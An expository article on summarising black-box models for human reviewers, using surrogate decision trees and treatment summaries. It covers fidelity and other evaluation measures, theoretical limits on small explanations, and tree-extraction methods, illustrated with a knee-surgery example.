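# Explaining learned models to human reviewers with decision trees and compact summaries

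## Decision trees, treatment summaries and the measures used to judge them

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from fitting data rather than from rules a person wrote. Hospitals, courts, lenders and internet companies use such models to predict outcomes and choose actions, and somebody usually has to approve, audit or act on the results, often without being able to read the model. Researchers have therefore tried to summarise a model's behaviour in a form short enough to take in at one sitting, such as a small decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction or an action) or a list of groups with a number beside each. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), an essay that argues against much of this work, traces it back to at least the early 1990s.

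An invented case makes the terms easier to hold on to. Each year 4,000 patients come to a hospital group with worn knees, and each gets either an operation or an exercise programme. A model fitted to past records takes in forty facts about a patient. It predicts how much better or worse the knee would work after a year with the operation than with the exercises, on a scale of 100 points. Wherever that difference is above zero, the model recommends the operation. The medical director has to approve the model before any surgeon acts on it, and the analysts can hand her one of these documents:

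- A tree with three questions. Is the patient over 60? For those over 60: is the cartilage loss severe? For everyone else: has the pain lasted more than a year? A yes to the follow-up question leads to the operation, a no to the exercises.
- A list of four groups with the predicted effect of operating on each: +12 points for over-60s with severe cartilage loss, −3 for other over-60s, +5 for younger patients with more than a year of pain, −6 for the remaining younger patients.
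- A spreadsheet with 4,000 rows, one predicted difference per patient.

The knee model is a *black box*, meaning the director can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. According to Rudin, this may be because the function is too complicated for anyone to understand or because a company owns it and keeps it secret. In either case, an analyst can fit an imitation of the model if she can enter patients' data and record the outputs.

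A *policy* is a rule that maps each situation to an action. When the action is a treatment, the policy is a *treatment rule*. Treatments need not be medical; in *Interpretable Personalized Experimentation*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2021) describe a system at Meta whose treatments include page layouts and login screens. They define the *treatment effect* for one person as T = Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the person's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it. For a knee patient, Y(1) is the outcome with the operation and Y(0) the outcome with the exercises instead. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient, so analysts can only estimate T from groups of people who did or did not get the treatment. The spreadsheet of everything the model predicts about the 4,000 patients therefore contains only estimates.

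A *segment* is a group of people who meet the same few conditions. It usually corresponds to one *leaf* of a tree, where the questions end and the tree gives its output. The list of four groups is a *treatment summary*, a compact account of which segments a rule treats, how, and with what estimated effect. Wu and colleagues produced one from a data set that pairs patient features from a trial of the Covid-19 drug remdesivir with simulated outcomes. The segment with the highest predicted effect, 0.018, consisted of patients who started the drug within 4.5 days of their first symptoms. The segment with the lowest, −0.03, consisted of patients who started between 4.5 and 10.5 days and had normal values on two blood tests. Each effect is an average over its segment, so the list would show the same +5 for younger knee patients with long-standing pain whether the effect was +5 for all of them or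 +15 for half and −5 for the other half.

### A tree that imitates and a tree that decides

Suppose the analysts ran all 4,000 patients through the black box and fitted a tree to its recommendations, ignoring what later happened to the patients. This is called *distillation*. The black box is the teacher, and the tree is the student, or *surrogate*. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, uses two terms to describe how a surrogate is built. L(g, h) measures how well the surrogate g matches the teacher h, and R(g) limits the surrogate's size or otherwise constrains its form. Most surrogates only have to match the teacher on a finite set of cases, so a match on these 4,000 patients doesn't guarantee a match on a patient unlike them.

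The hospital could instead switch off the black box and treat patients as the tree directs. The tree might be a bad treatment rule, but it could not misdescribe the model, because it would be the model. A surrogate tree describes a separate model and can misdescribe it. Suppose a 55-year-old man has had knee pain for two years and is on blood thinners. The tree assigns him the operation, but the black box, which has blood thinners among its forty inputs, assigns him the exercises. If the hospital has deployed the tree, he gets the operation, as the director expects from reading it. If the tree is a surrogate, he gets the exercises, and the director has approved a different rule from the one she read. The two kinds of tree can look identical on paper, so a reviewer has to ask whether the tree is the deployed model or a surrogate for it.

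Wu and colleagues' system refits a surrogate tree each time a black box is retrained, and it can also replace the black box with a tree that engineers write out as a few if-else statements. On the remdesivir data, the surrogate divided patients by timing and blood values, while one tree fitted as a policy divided them only by whether they started the drug less than 11 days after their first symptoms.

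Rudin holds that high-stakes decisions call for a model that people can read directly. She argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched it everywhere would make the black box unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, the reader does not know which 10% to distrust. She also makes a point about the features a surrogate uses, which I think matters more than the percentages.

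A surrogate can reproduce nearly all of a model's outputs while using different inputs from the model. Criminal history and age both correlate with race in American data on rearrest, so a surrogate could closely match a rearrest model with a rule about race, even if race is not among the model's inputs. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) cites attempts to measure agreement in feature use separately, called "internal fidelity", by comparing each feature's contribution in the surrogate and in the black box.

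Her claim that a perfect match is impossible is slightly too strong. The 2026 survey cites a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer, whose algorithm can compile a random forest or a boosted ensemble (models that pool the outputs of many trees) into one tree with the same output for every possible input. The algorithm produces the smallest such tree, but even that may be far too big to read.

Replacing the black box may also reduce accuracy somewhat. Rudin says the difference is often insignificant when the data come as tables of meaningful features. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a modest difference, with the black box scoring 0.917 and a readable additive model 0.900. The score is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The paper concludes that a black box with explanations does well on this evidence,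 but acknowledges that no fidelity measure can show whether people can audit or contest a decision.

### Five ways for a tree to be good

People mean at least five different things when they call a tree good, and ten patients are enough to show how these differ. For this example, we assume that someone knows the better treatment for each patient. The table also includes an "outcome tree", which the analysts fitted to past patients' results without using the black box. Patient 8 is the man on blood thinners.

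| Patient | Better treatment | Black box | Surrogate tree | Outcome tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | operation | operation | operation | exercises |
| 2 | operation | operation | operation | operation |
| 3 | exercises | operation | operation | exercises |
| 4 | exercises | exercises | exercises | exercises |
| 5 | exercises | exercises | exercises | exercises |
| 6 | operation | exercises | exercises | operation |
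| 7 | exercises | operation | operation | exercises |
| 8 | exercises | exercises | operation | exercises |
| 9 | exercises | exercises | exercises | exercises |
| 10 | operation | exercises | exercises | operation |

*Fidelity* is the share of cases in which a surrogate gives the same output as the model it explains. The surrogate tree differs from the black box only on patient 8, so its fidelity is 9 out of 10. *Accuracy* is the share of cases in which a model's output matches the truth. It is 5 out of 10 for the surrogate and 6 out of 10 for the black box. The outcome tree has an accuracy of 9 out of 10 and a fidelity of 5 out of 10, so it would be a better treatment rule than the black box but useless as a description of it.

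A surrogate's accuracy and its fidelity to the model constrain each other. Its accuracy can differ from the model's by at most the share of cases on which the two disagree, so a very faithful copy of a poor model must also predict poorly. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik measured both on trees they distilled from neural networks. For heart disease, the trees matched the network on 94.1% of test cases and were right on 81.8%. For a DNA sequence task, accuracy was higher than fidelity, at 87.6% compared with 85.7%.

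Counting how often a surrogate matches the model works for recommendations but not for predicted effects, which are numbers. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) uses the share of matches for labels and one minus the average relative error for numbers. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) compares log-odds, the logarithm of the odds a model assigns to an event. The average gap between surrogate and model was 0.126 for a language model's surrogates and 0.186 for an analyst's. The choice of measure matters to the director because predicted effects of +1 and +30 lead to the same recommendation and would count as a match.

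*Succinctness* is how short an explanation is. The surrogate has three questions and four leaves. A fourth question, about blood thinners, would correct patient 8 and raise fidelity to 10 out of 10, but it would lengthen the tree. Length can also be counted in different ways. Craven and Shavlik allowed questions such as "do at least two of these four conditions hold?", and their heart-disease trees averaged fewer questions than a standard method's (11.8 against 17.5) but more symbols (20.8 against 17.5). They used both counts as stand-ins for comprehensibility, which they found hard to measure directly. Lipton (2016) adds in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the length of the path any one case takes through it. In the director's tree, for example, each patient's path includes only two of the three questions.

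*Simulatability* is how well a person can predict the model's output from the explanation. One way to measure it is to hide the black box's column, give the director the surrogate tree and the ten patients, and count how many of the black box's recommendations she predicts correctly. If she reads the tree perfectly, she scores 9, because the tree gives the wrong answer for patient 8. If she misreads it for patients 2 and 5, she scores 7. The score therefore reflects both the tree's errors and the reader's. Lipton applies the word to the model itself, asking whether a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and he says that trees do not automatically qualify. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its trees for this reason. Asking readers to rate an explanation cannot replace the test, because in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) users'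 ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped them.

*Decision quality* is how good the reviewer's own final decisions are, measured against the outcome or the correct answer. If the director follows the black box except on patients 3 and 7, whose weak hearts worry her, she gets 8 out of 10 decisions right, even though she correctly predicted the model's output for only 7 patients. A colleague who predicts the model perfectly and always defers to it gets 6 right.

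The percentage of correct decisions counts every mistake equally. *Policy value*, the average outcome expected if everyone were treated as a policy says, gives more weight to a mistake that lowers a patient's outcome by 20 points than to one that lowers it by a single point. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, by Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, similarly scored professional fraud analysts' decisions by the share of possible revenue lost to mistakes. Analysts decided 76.6% of transactions correctly with the transaction data alone, and 83.2% when they also had a model score and explanations from LIME, a method that lists the features behind one prediction. Yet the share of revenue lost rose from 9.5% to 11.6%. With 500 transactions per condition, the difference in revenue lost may be noise, but a study that reported only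 the percentage correct would have shown only an improvement.

### Three levels of evidence

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do. Their *functionally-grounded* level involves no human participants. At this level, an analyst could evaluate the knee tree in an afternoon by computing its fidelity and counting its leaves. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, collected such metrics from 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups.

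Computation is the right way to check whether a surrogate matches its model, because readers judge this poorly. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that someone who meets a strange explanation cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault, and that an explanation can seem plausible without being faithful. But counting a tree's leaves cannot establish that anyone understands it. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend computed measures mainly for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated.

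*Human-grounded* evaluation tests explanations in experiments, usually with lay people and simplified tasks. Participants may predict a model's output from an explanation, say what would have to change for the output to change, or pick the better of two explanations. Because lay volunteers are cheaper and easier to find than experts such as surgeons, researchers can vary the size of a tree or the time allowed and measure the effect. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues gave people profiles of students or houses and asked how a model would classify them. They found no statistically significant difference in explainability between black boxes and supposedly readable models, including decision trees. This result challenges the assumption that trees are easy for people to understand.

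Some researchers now use language models in place of human readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models can bypass the explanation, in which case a high score is little evidence that the explanation communicated anything.

Results from lay people on a simplified task may not carry over to a surgeon who has her own knowledge of the patient and is responsible for the result. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that they generally do not. In *application-grounded* evaluation, experts therefore do their real task, or something close to it, and evaluators check whether they do it better with the explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest using explanations written by people as a baseline. In the hospital example, directors would review real treatment rules using the tree, the segment list or the spreadsheet.

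Only this level directly tests whether a summary improves the decisions it was made for, but it is expensive and tends to involve few people. Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts, too few to assign different people to different conditions, so they randomised transactions and introduced the model score and the explanations in successive stages. A result from one fraud team may not hold for another, and is even less likely to hold for knee surgery. If decisions fail to improve, researchers cannot tell from that result alone whether the explanation was unfaithful, the readers misread it or they ignored it. They need the cheaper kinds of study to find out.

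Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to match their claims to the kind of evaluation they ran. Fidelity and leaf counts can support the claim that a tree is faithful and short, but not that it helps a director decide. Tests with people seem to be rare. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainability and could confirm a human evaluation in 128 of them, or 0.7%. That figure is probably much too low, because they looked for human evaluations only in papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation". An earlier survey they cite found tests with users in one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences.

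## What theory says a small explanation must leave out

Some rules that are easy to state in a sentence cannot be captured by a small tree. Suppose the knee model reduces each patient to two scores between 0 and 1, x1 for the expected relief from an operation and x2 for the surgical risk, and recommends the operation when x1 is greater than x2. On a chart with x1 on the horizontal axis and x2 on the vertical axis, the boundary between the two recommendations is the diagonal of a square. Each question in an ordinary tree compares one score with one number, so every leaf is a rectangle and the tree can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

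### A diagonal rule and a parity rule

An analyst can build a tree with L leaves by cutting x1 into L/2 strips of equal width and giving each strip one threshold on x2, at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. The tree is wrong in two triangles per strip, between the step and the diagonal. Each triangle has two sides of length 1/L and an area of 1/(2L²). There are L triangles, so if patients are spread evenly over the square, the tree and the rule disagree on 1/(2L) of them. A fidelity of 93.75% takes 8 leaves, 99% takes 50, and 99.9% takes 500.

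No other arrangement of the leaves gives a lower error. A leaf that contains a stretch of the diagonal also contains the whole square around that stretch, and it gets half of that square wrong whatever it outputs. The sides of these squares add up to 1, so with L leaves the total error is smallest when there are L equal squares, which again gives 1/(2L).

Parity is worse. A parity model recommends the operation when an odd number of n yes-or-no facts about a patient are true. Any path with fewer than n questions leaves out at least one fact, and changing that fact reverses the recommendation. If all combinations of facts are equally common, the model recommends the operation for half the patients at every such leaf, so a tree of depth below n has a fidelity of exactly 50%. With ten facts, a tree that asks nine questions on every path has 512 leaves and still has 50% fidelity, while adding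 the tenth question to every path raises it to 100%. An analyst who tracked fidelity as the tree grew would see no improvement before the tenth level.

Both results depend on which questions the tree may contain. If "is x1 greater than x2?" counts as a single question, the diagonal rule needs two leaves. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, take a yes-or-no rule and a fixed set of simple questions and ask how deep a tree has to be to approximate the rule. They prove that there are only three possibilities:

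- For some populations, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the rule.
- For every population some tree gets as close as desired, but no limit on depth, even one that grows with the accuracy required, holds for all populations.
- One fixed depth is enough for every population and every level of accuracy.

The diagonal rule with one-score questions is a case of the second kind, because the number of leaves the tree needs depends on where the patients lie. If they all lay within 0.1 of the diagonal, the same eight-leaf tree would agree with the model on only 68% of them, and reaching 99% agreement would take 264 leaves.

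### What a disagreement costs

Patients close to the diagonal are also the ones for whom the choice matters least, and fidelity ignores this. Let τ(x) be the effect of treating a patient with features x, and suppose the full rule treats exactly when τ(x) is positive. Where the full rule and a simplified rule agree, the simplification costs nothing. If the full rule treats and the simplified rule doesn't, the patient loses τ(x). If the simplified rule treats and the full rule doesn't, τ(x) is zero or negative and the patient loses −τ(x). Either way the loss is |τ(x)|, so

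lost policy value = average over all patients of |τ(x)| where the rules differ, and 0 where they agree.

The average loss per patient from using a tree equals the share of disputed patients multiplied by their average stakes. Suppose the hospital measures outcomes in months without pain, and two trees each have a fidelity of 90%. If the stakes in the first tree's disputed tenth average 0.1 months, the loss is 0.01 months per patient, or 40 months across the 4,000 patients. If the stakes in the second tree's disputed tenth average 3 months, the loss is 0.3 months per patient, or 1,200 months. Because both trees have the same fidelity, the director cannot use it to tell which one would lead to the larger loss.

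Suppose, for the diagonal rule, that patients are spread evenly and the effect of operating is x1 − x2. The staircase tree loses 1/(6L²) per patient, while the full rule gains 1/6 over operating on nobody. The eight-leaf tree disagrees with the model on 6.25% of patients but loses only 1/64 of the benefit, about 1.6%. For parity, however, if the operation helps or harms every patient by the same amount, a tree with 50% fidelity loses the entire benefit.

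So far τ(x) has been the true effect, but in practice the full rule treats a patient when an *estimate* of τ(x) is positive. If the estimate has the wrong sign, the patient does better when the tree disagrees with the full rule. The loss from using the tree is now the average true benefit of following the full rule instead, which can be negative. Suppose the right decision is worth 3 months to each patient in the tenth where the two rules disagree. If the full rule is right for all of them, the loss is 0.3 months per patient, averaged over all patients. If it is right for two thirds of them, the loss is 0.1 months. If it is right for fewer than half, the tree is the better rule, which is one reason to consider fitting a simple rule directly to outcomes.

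An analyst who puts the model's own estimates into the formula will miss this, because absolute values are never negative. If the operation made no difference to any disputed patient and the estimates were off by a month in either direction, the formula would give a loss of 0.1 months per patient when the true loss was zero.

A randomised trial avoids the problem because the analyst can compare treated and untreated patients within each disputed group, without knowing the effect for any individual. But the disputed groups are small. With 4,000 trial patients split evenly between the two treatments, and outcomes with a standard deviation of 12 months, the standard error of the estimated loss is about 0.12 months per patient. The trial would probably detect a loss of 0.3 months, but it could not detect a loss of 0.01 months.

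### Limits on explanations of any form

Trees do badly on the diagonal and on parity, but a sentence can describe either rule exactly. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) looks for limits that apply to every form of explanation. Rao treats an explanation g as a function that approximates the model f and measures each by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The main theorem is that if K(g) is less than K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then g and f differ on at least one input. This is because if g matched f on every input, the program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could be no larger than K(g).

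This is close to a definition. K(f) is the length of the shortest exact description of f, so nothing shorter can be an exact description. The theorem also promises less than it may seem to:

- K measures what a model computes, and a model's file can be far longer. A network with a billion weights that computes parity has a tiny K, so a short and exact explanation of it exists. No algorithm can compute K in general, so an auditor usually can't tell whether a model is of this kind.
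- One disagreement is enough to satisfy the theorem, and it may concern a combination of features that no patient will ever have.
- A program can be short and still unreadable, so a low K does not make an explanation clear to the director.

Rao then shows that a simpler explanation's worst error is at least the smallest possible distance between the model's output and any different output. For yes-or-no recommendations, this only restates that the explanation is wrong on some input. Predicted effects can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so for them the bound is zero and rules nothing out. Rao uses the bound to argue that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, interpretable explanations and negligible error. That argument depends on the error growing as the model becomes more complex than its explanation, but the bound doesn't grow. The conclusion holds if "negligible"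 means no error on any input, but I don't think Rao has proved it for average error, which is what fidelity measures.

The result on random rules is more informative, though Rao overstates it. Take a rule that assigns yes or no at random to every combination of n facts. Listing all its outputs takes 2ⁿ bits. Rao's proof multiplies the number of short programs by the chance that a given one matches a random rule well. This shows that nearly every such rule differs on at least a quarter of inputs from any explanation up to about 18% as long as the full list. With twenty facts, that is about 189,000 bits, far more than any tree a director would read. Rao claims the same for any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list, but an explanation could list 60% of the outputs, give the more common answer for the rest, and be wrong on at most 20% of inputs. Learned models are not random rules,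 however. A random rule could not be learned from past patients, because its outputs for them would reveal nothing about the next one.

Rao explains models whose output changes gradually by dividing the input space into small cubes and listing one output for each. If every feature runs from 0 to 1 and the outputs for two inputs never differ by more than the distance between those inputs, keeping the error to at most 0.05 takes 225 cubes with two features and about 10¹⁵ with ten. Those numbers are always enough, but some models need far fewer. Rao also states a lower bound for every model of this kind, but a constant model needs only one cube, so the bound can hold only for the hardest models in the class.

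Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a more substantial result that accounts for the difficulty of the task. They measure how poorly a model predicts the right output by its average log-perplexity. Apart from small terms, this plus the length of a completely faithful explanation must be at least the average number of bits needed to specify the right output given the input. If correct answers take 10,000 bits and the model's predictions leave 2,000 bits of uncertainty, an exact explanation of the model needs at least roughly 8,000 bits. Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations are always incomplete. Their inequality matters for systems that produce text or images, but it barely constrains explanations of a treatment rule, because "operate" or "don't operate" takes a single bit.

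### The price of describing clusters with a tree

The most precise results about small trees concern clustering, which sorts unlabelled data, such as a supermarket's customers, into k groups around k centres. The *k-medians* method minimises the total distance from points to their centres, where distance is the sum of the differences in each feature. *K-means* minimises the total squared distance. Both methods can use every feature at once to assign a point to a group. In *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020) asked how much these totals rise if the groups must be defined by a tree with k leaves, one per group. The *price of explainability* is the worst-case ratio between the total for the best such tree and the total for the best unrestricted clustering.

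*The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (Gupta, Pittu and colleagues, 2023) later came close to settling the question. In the table, d is the number of features and H(k−1) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k−1).

| Clusters and source | k-medians | k-means |
|---|---|---|
| 2 clusters, Dasgupta and colleagues | between 2 − 1/d and 2 | between 3(1 − 1/d)² and 4 |
| k clusters, Dasgupta and colleagues | between order log k and order k | between order log k and order k² |
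| k clusters, best later bounds | between about ln k and 1 + H(k−1) | between order k and order k ln ln k |

The later k-medians bound is 2.83 for four clusters and 3.83 for ten. *SpEx* (2025) still gives the later bounds as the best known.

The k-medians bound comes from a simple algorithm that starts from an existing clustering and draws thresholds at random among those that separate some of the centres, until each centre has its own leaf. In the worst case, a point is at distance 1 from its own centre and at a huge distance D from the k − 1 others, each in a different direction. When j distant centres remain, the chance that the next threshold cuts the point off from its own centre is about 1/(jD). That mistake puts the point about D from its assigned centre, so it adds 1/j to the expected distance. Adding these up for every j from k − 1 down to 1 gives H(k−1), and the original distance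 of 1 brings the total to 1 + H(k−1).

*Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (Fleissner, Zarvandi and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) notes that the known worst cases for k-medians can be adapted so that a tree puts almost every point in the right cluster, yet the price of explainability still grows with log k. In these cases, rare but serious mistakes account for nearly all of that price, as they can for treatment rules.

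A tree fitted to a model's labels can match nearly all of them and still group the data badly, as an example from Dasgupta and colleagues shows. Two clusters of 500 points each lie close to (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and a third consists of two points far above them, at (−2, v) and (2, v). ID3, a standard tree-fitting method, first separates the two large clusters because that split gives the most information about the labels. This also separates the two distant points, and with only three leaves, one of them ends up in a leaf with 500 points from a large cluster. The tree matches the labels on 1,001 of 1,002 points, but its clustering error, which is based on how far points lie from their cluster centres, grows without limit as v increases. A tree that splits off the distant pair first avoids this.

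Relaxing the form of the tree can reduce the loss in clustering quality. *SpEx* cites work in which more expressive trees reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, though they are arguably harder to understand. *Explaining Kernel Clustering via Decision Trees* (2024) cites better bounds for trees with more than k leaves, and a proof that the trees cannot in general be made shallower. Dasgupta and colleagues' simplest example shows why depth cannot always be reduced. It has k − 1 points that each have a 1 in a different feature and 0 elsewhere, plus one point with 0 everywhere. Any tree that leaves out one of the k − 1 features puts two of the points in the same leaf.

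### Finding the best small tree

Even where a good small tree exists, finding it can be hard. *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* (Hyafil and Rivest, 1976) proves this for trees that identify each object in a collection through yes-or-no tests, using as few tests as possible on average. *NP-complete* means that a fast algorithm for every instance of this problem would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems with no known fast algorithm. Later researchers proved similar results for finding the smallest tree that fits a set of labelled examples, which is closer to the analysts' problem. For clustering, Gupta and colleagues proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a tree within a factor of about (ln k)/2 of the best one, unless fast algorithms exist for all NP-complete problems.

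These results describe how the work grows with the size of the problem, but a tree for a human reader is small. If the knee model's forty inputs were all yes-or-no facts, there would be 60,840 ways to choose the questions for a two-level tree like the director's, and a computer could try them all. With four full levels there would be more than 10²³ ways, although search software can rule out many without trying each one. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports a proof by an AI research agent that an algorithm can achieve the 1 + H(k−1) bound without using randomness when k or the number of features is fixed. No proof assistant has checked the proof, but the result for fixed k is unsurprising, since an algorithm can then try every tree in polynomial time.

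Accepting a close match instead of an exact one also makes a small tree easier to find. Mehta and Raghavan give an algorithm that takes a yes-or-no function written in certain other forms and finds a tree that approximates it as closely as desired and is no larger than the smallest exact tree. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. They extend the result to functions known only through random evaluations, which is closer to what an analyst with a black box faces.

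### Worst cases and real data

A worst-case bound covers every possible data set, including ones that never occur in practice. Fleissner and colleagues point out that the clustering bounds are the same for well-separated groups and adversarial examples, and they cite experiments in which the price of explainability was close to 1 on several real data sets. Their partial explanation uses an *explainability-to-noise ratio*. For each pair of groups, they take the feature that best separates the two centres and divide the gap by the typical spread of the data along that feature. The ratio is the smallest of these values over all pairs. If extreme values are rare enough within each group, the price of explainability approaches 1 as this ratio grows.

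The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. With four equally large groups and the constants in its formula set to 1, it improves on the general k-medians bound of 2.83 only when the ratio exceeds about 12, and it reaches 1.2 at a ratio of 30. Few real groups are that far apart, so when a tree loses little accuracy relative to the best unrestricted clustering on real data, the reason is mostly something the theorem doesn't capture. Good separation isn't always enough either, since the examples behind the general lower bounds consist of fairly well-separated clusters.

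The parity result depends just as heavily on its assumption that all combinations of facts are equally common, which is never true in a hospital. If the ten facts were ten rare complications and 90% of patients had none of them, a tree with a single leaf marked "exercises" would agree with the parity rule on at least 90% of patients. Rao shows more generally that, for models whose output changes gradually, the number of cubes an explanation needs depends on the dimension of the region where the data lie, which can be much lower than the number of features. If records with 1,000 features lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000. The cube recipe can still take around 10¹⁵ cubes in ten dimensions, so this result alone does not explain why a tree with a dozen leaves would ever be faithful. Analysts have to measure whether such a tree is faithful to a particular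 model on a particular population.

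## Measured fidelity of decision trees extracted from learned models

An analyst can extract a tree from any black box that she can run on inputs of her choosing. Most methods follow much the same steps:

1. Run the model on real cases, such as the hospital's 4,000 patients, and record its outputs.
2. Generate additional cases and run the model on those as well.
3. Grow the tree from the top, choosing at each point the question that best separates cases with different outputs.
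4. Stop when the tree reaches a size limit or when nearly all the cases at each leaf have the same output.

Questions are often chosen using *Gini impurity*. For a group in which the model recommends the operation to a share p of patients, it equals 1 − p² − (1 − p)². It is 0 when everyone gets the same recommendation and 0.5 when the group is evenly divided. Suppose the knee model recommends the operation to 40% of all patients, which gives an impurity of 0.48. Half the patients are over 60, and the model recommends the operation to 60% of them and 20% of the rest. A question about age produces two groups with impurities of 0.48 and 0.32. Their average is 0.40, so the question gains 0.08. Suppose also that 8% of patients take blood thinners and that the model recommends exercises to all of them. A question about blood thinners fully determines the recommendation for these patients but gains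 only 0.028 because they are so few. A *greedy* method takes the question with the highest gain and never revises the choice.

The generated cases are necessary because each question divides the real patients into smaller groups. After four questions, the 4,000 patients fall into groups of 250 on average. After eight, the groups average about 16 patients, which is too few for choosing another good question.

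### Trepan

Craven and Shavlik used generated cases in Trepan, their 1996 extraction algorithm. Trepan uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each question. If too few real cases reach a point in the tree, it generates more that meet all the conditions on the path to that point. It draws each feature separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, so a generated knee patient could be 25 years old and have had 30 years of pain. Trepan may therefore choose some questions because they separate patients who cannot exist.

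Trepan decides which leaf n to split next with the score

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the share of all cases that end up at the leaf. This is simply the share of all cases that are at this leaf and on which tree and model disagree. A leaf with 30% of patients and 90% fidelity scores 0.03, while a leaf with 2% of patients and 50% fidelity scores 0.01. Trepan splits the large leaf first, and if it then reaches its size limit, the small leaf keeps its 50%.

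Trepan's trees were limited to 15 questions in the experiments. On held-out cases from four tasks, they agreed with their neural networks 85.7% to 95.9% of the time and averaged about 9 to 12 questions. On the largest task, recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins, Trepan's trees averaged 10 questions and classified 91.4% of cases correctly. Trees that a standard method fitted directly to the data averaged 155 questions and classified 90.3% correctly. Trepan's questions were longer, but its trees were still much smaller when measured by individual conditions, averaging 36 against 155. The networks were tiny by later standards, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units.

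### A diabetes model and its readers

Bastani, Bastani and Kim, in *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, generate more realistic cases by fitting a mixture of normal distributions to the training data. Features are independent within each component, but the mixture can still link them, for example with one component for older patients with severe cartilage loss and another for younger patients with mild loss. For every leaf, the algorithm draws new cases that meet the leaf's conditions, labels them with the black box and finds the question with the highest Gini gain. It then splits the leaf whose best question has the highest gain.

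This gain does not depend on how many cases reach the leaf. If the model's recommendations are evenly divided at the leaf with 2% of patients, a question there can yield a gain of up to 0.5. At the leaf with 30% of patients, where 90% get the same recommendation, the gain is at most 0.18. The algorithm may therefore split the small leaf first, which can help a small group but may lower average fidelity for a given number of leaves.

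The paper proves that as the number of generated cases grows, the extracted tree converges to the tree the same greedy procedure would grow with unlimited cases. More queries therefore remove sampling noise, but they don't make a small tree match a complicated model or correct a mixture that describes the patients badly.

The experiment extracted a tree from a random forest that predicted diabetes from 382 features in the records of 578 patients. Fidelity was measured as the probability that the tree ranks a random case the forest labels positive above one the forest labels negative, rather than as the share of matching predictions. The extracted tree scored 0.94 on held-out patients, while a rule list (a chain of if-then-else rules) and an ordinary decision tree both scored below 0.9. The size of the difference is uncertain because only about 170 patients were held out.

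In the user study, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students with some background in machine learning or data science five questions about the extracted tree and five similar ones about the rule list. One question described a group of patients and asked whether they were at high risk "according to the decision tree". The students were more accurate with the tree (p = 0.02), even though it was much larger than the list. With the list, many kept applying later rules after an earlier one had already settled the case. On one question that tested this, 65% answered correctly with the list and 91% with the tree. The correct answers came from the tree or the list, not the forest, so the study measured how well people read an explanation, not how faithfully it represented the forest. Users struggled with trees of more than 32 leaves.

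Three physicians then reviewed the tree. It rated patients over 50 with high cholesterol as high risk for diabetes unless they also had an unrelated diagnosis, such as a fungal nail infection or abdominal pain. This surprised the physicians, because more diagnoses usually mean worse health, but they suggested that patients with more diagnoses see doctors more often and so get more help to prevent diabetes. The researchers checked this explanation on 9,370 patients from 375 other healthcare providers. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, diabetes was more common in those who had made no visits in the past year than in those who had made one. If a hospital had used the model to decide who gets preventive help, it might have withdrawn that help from people whose risk was low only because they were getting it.

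This is good evidence that a tree can help experts find a real flaw. It is weaker evidence for the paper's further claim that a hospital can deploy the black box with some confidence once experts have approved the tree. That claim holds only if any serious bias in the model also appears in the tree, which an average fidelity score cannot guarantee.

### Where the disagreements fall

Suppose the director's three-question tree matches the knee model on 95% of 10,000 patients. The model recommends exercises for all 800 patients who take blood thinners, but the tree has no question about blood thinners and assigns 500 of them to the operation. Those 500 account for all the disagreements, so the tree's fidelity is 100% for the other 9,200 patients and 37.5% (300/800) for those on blood thinners, which is lower than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

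In this example the model's recommendations are more cautious than the tree's. If the model instead recommended operations to patients on blood thinners and the tree showed exercises, the fidelity would still be 95%, but the director could approve a dangerous rule that she had never seen.

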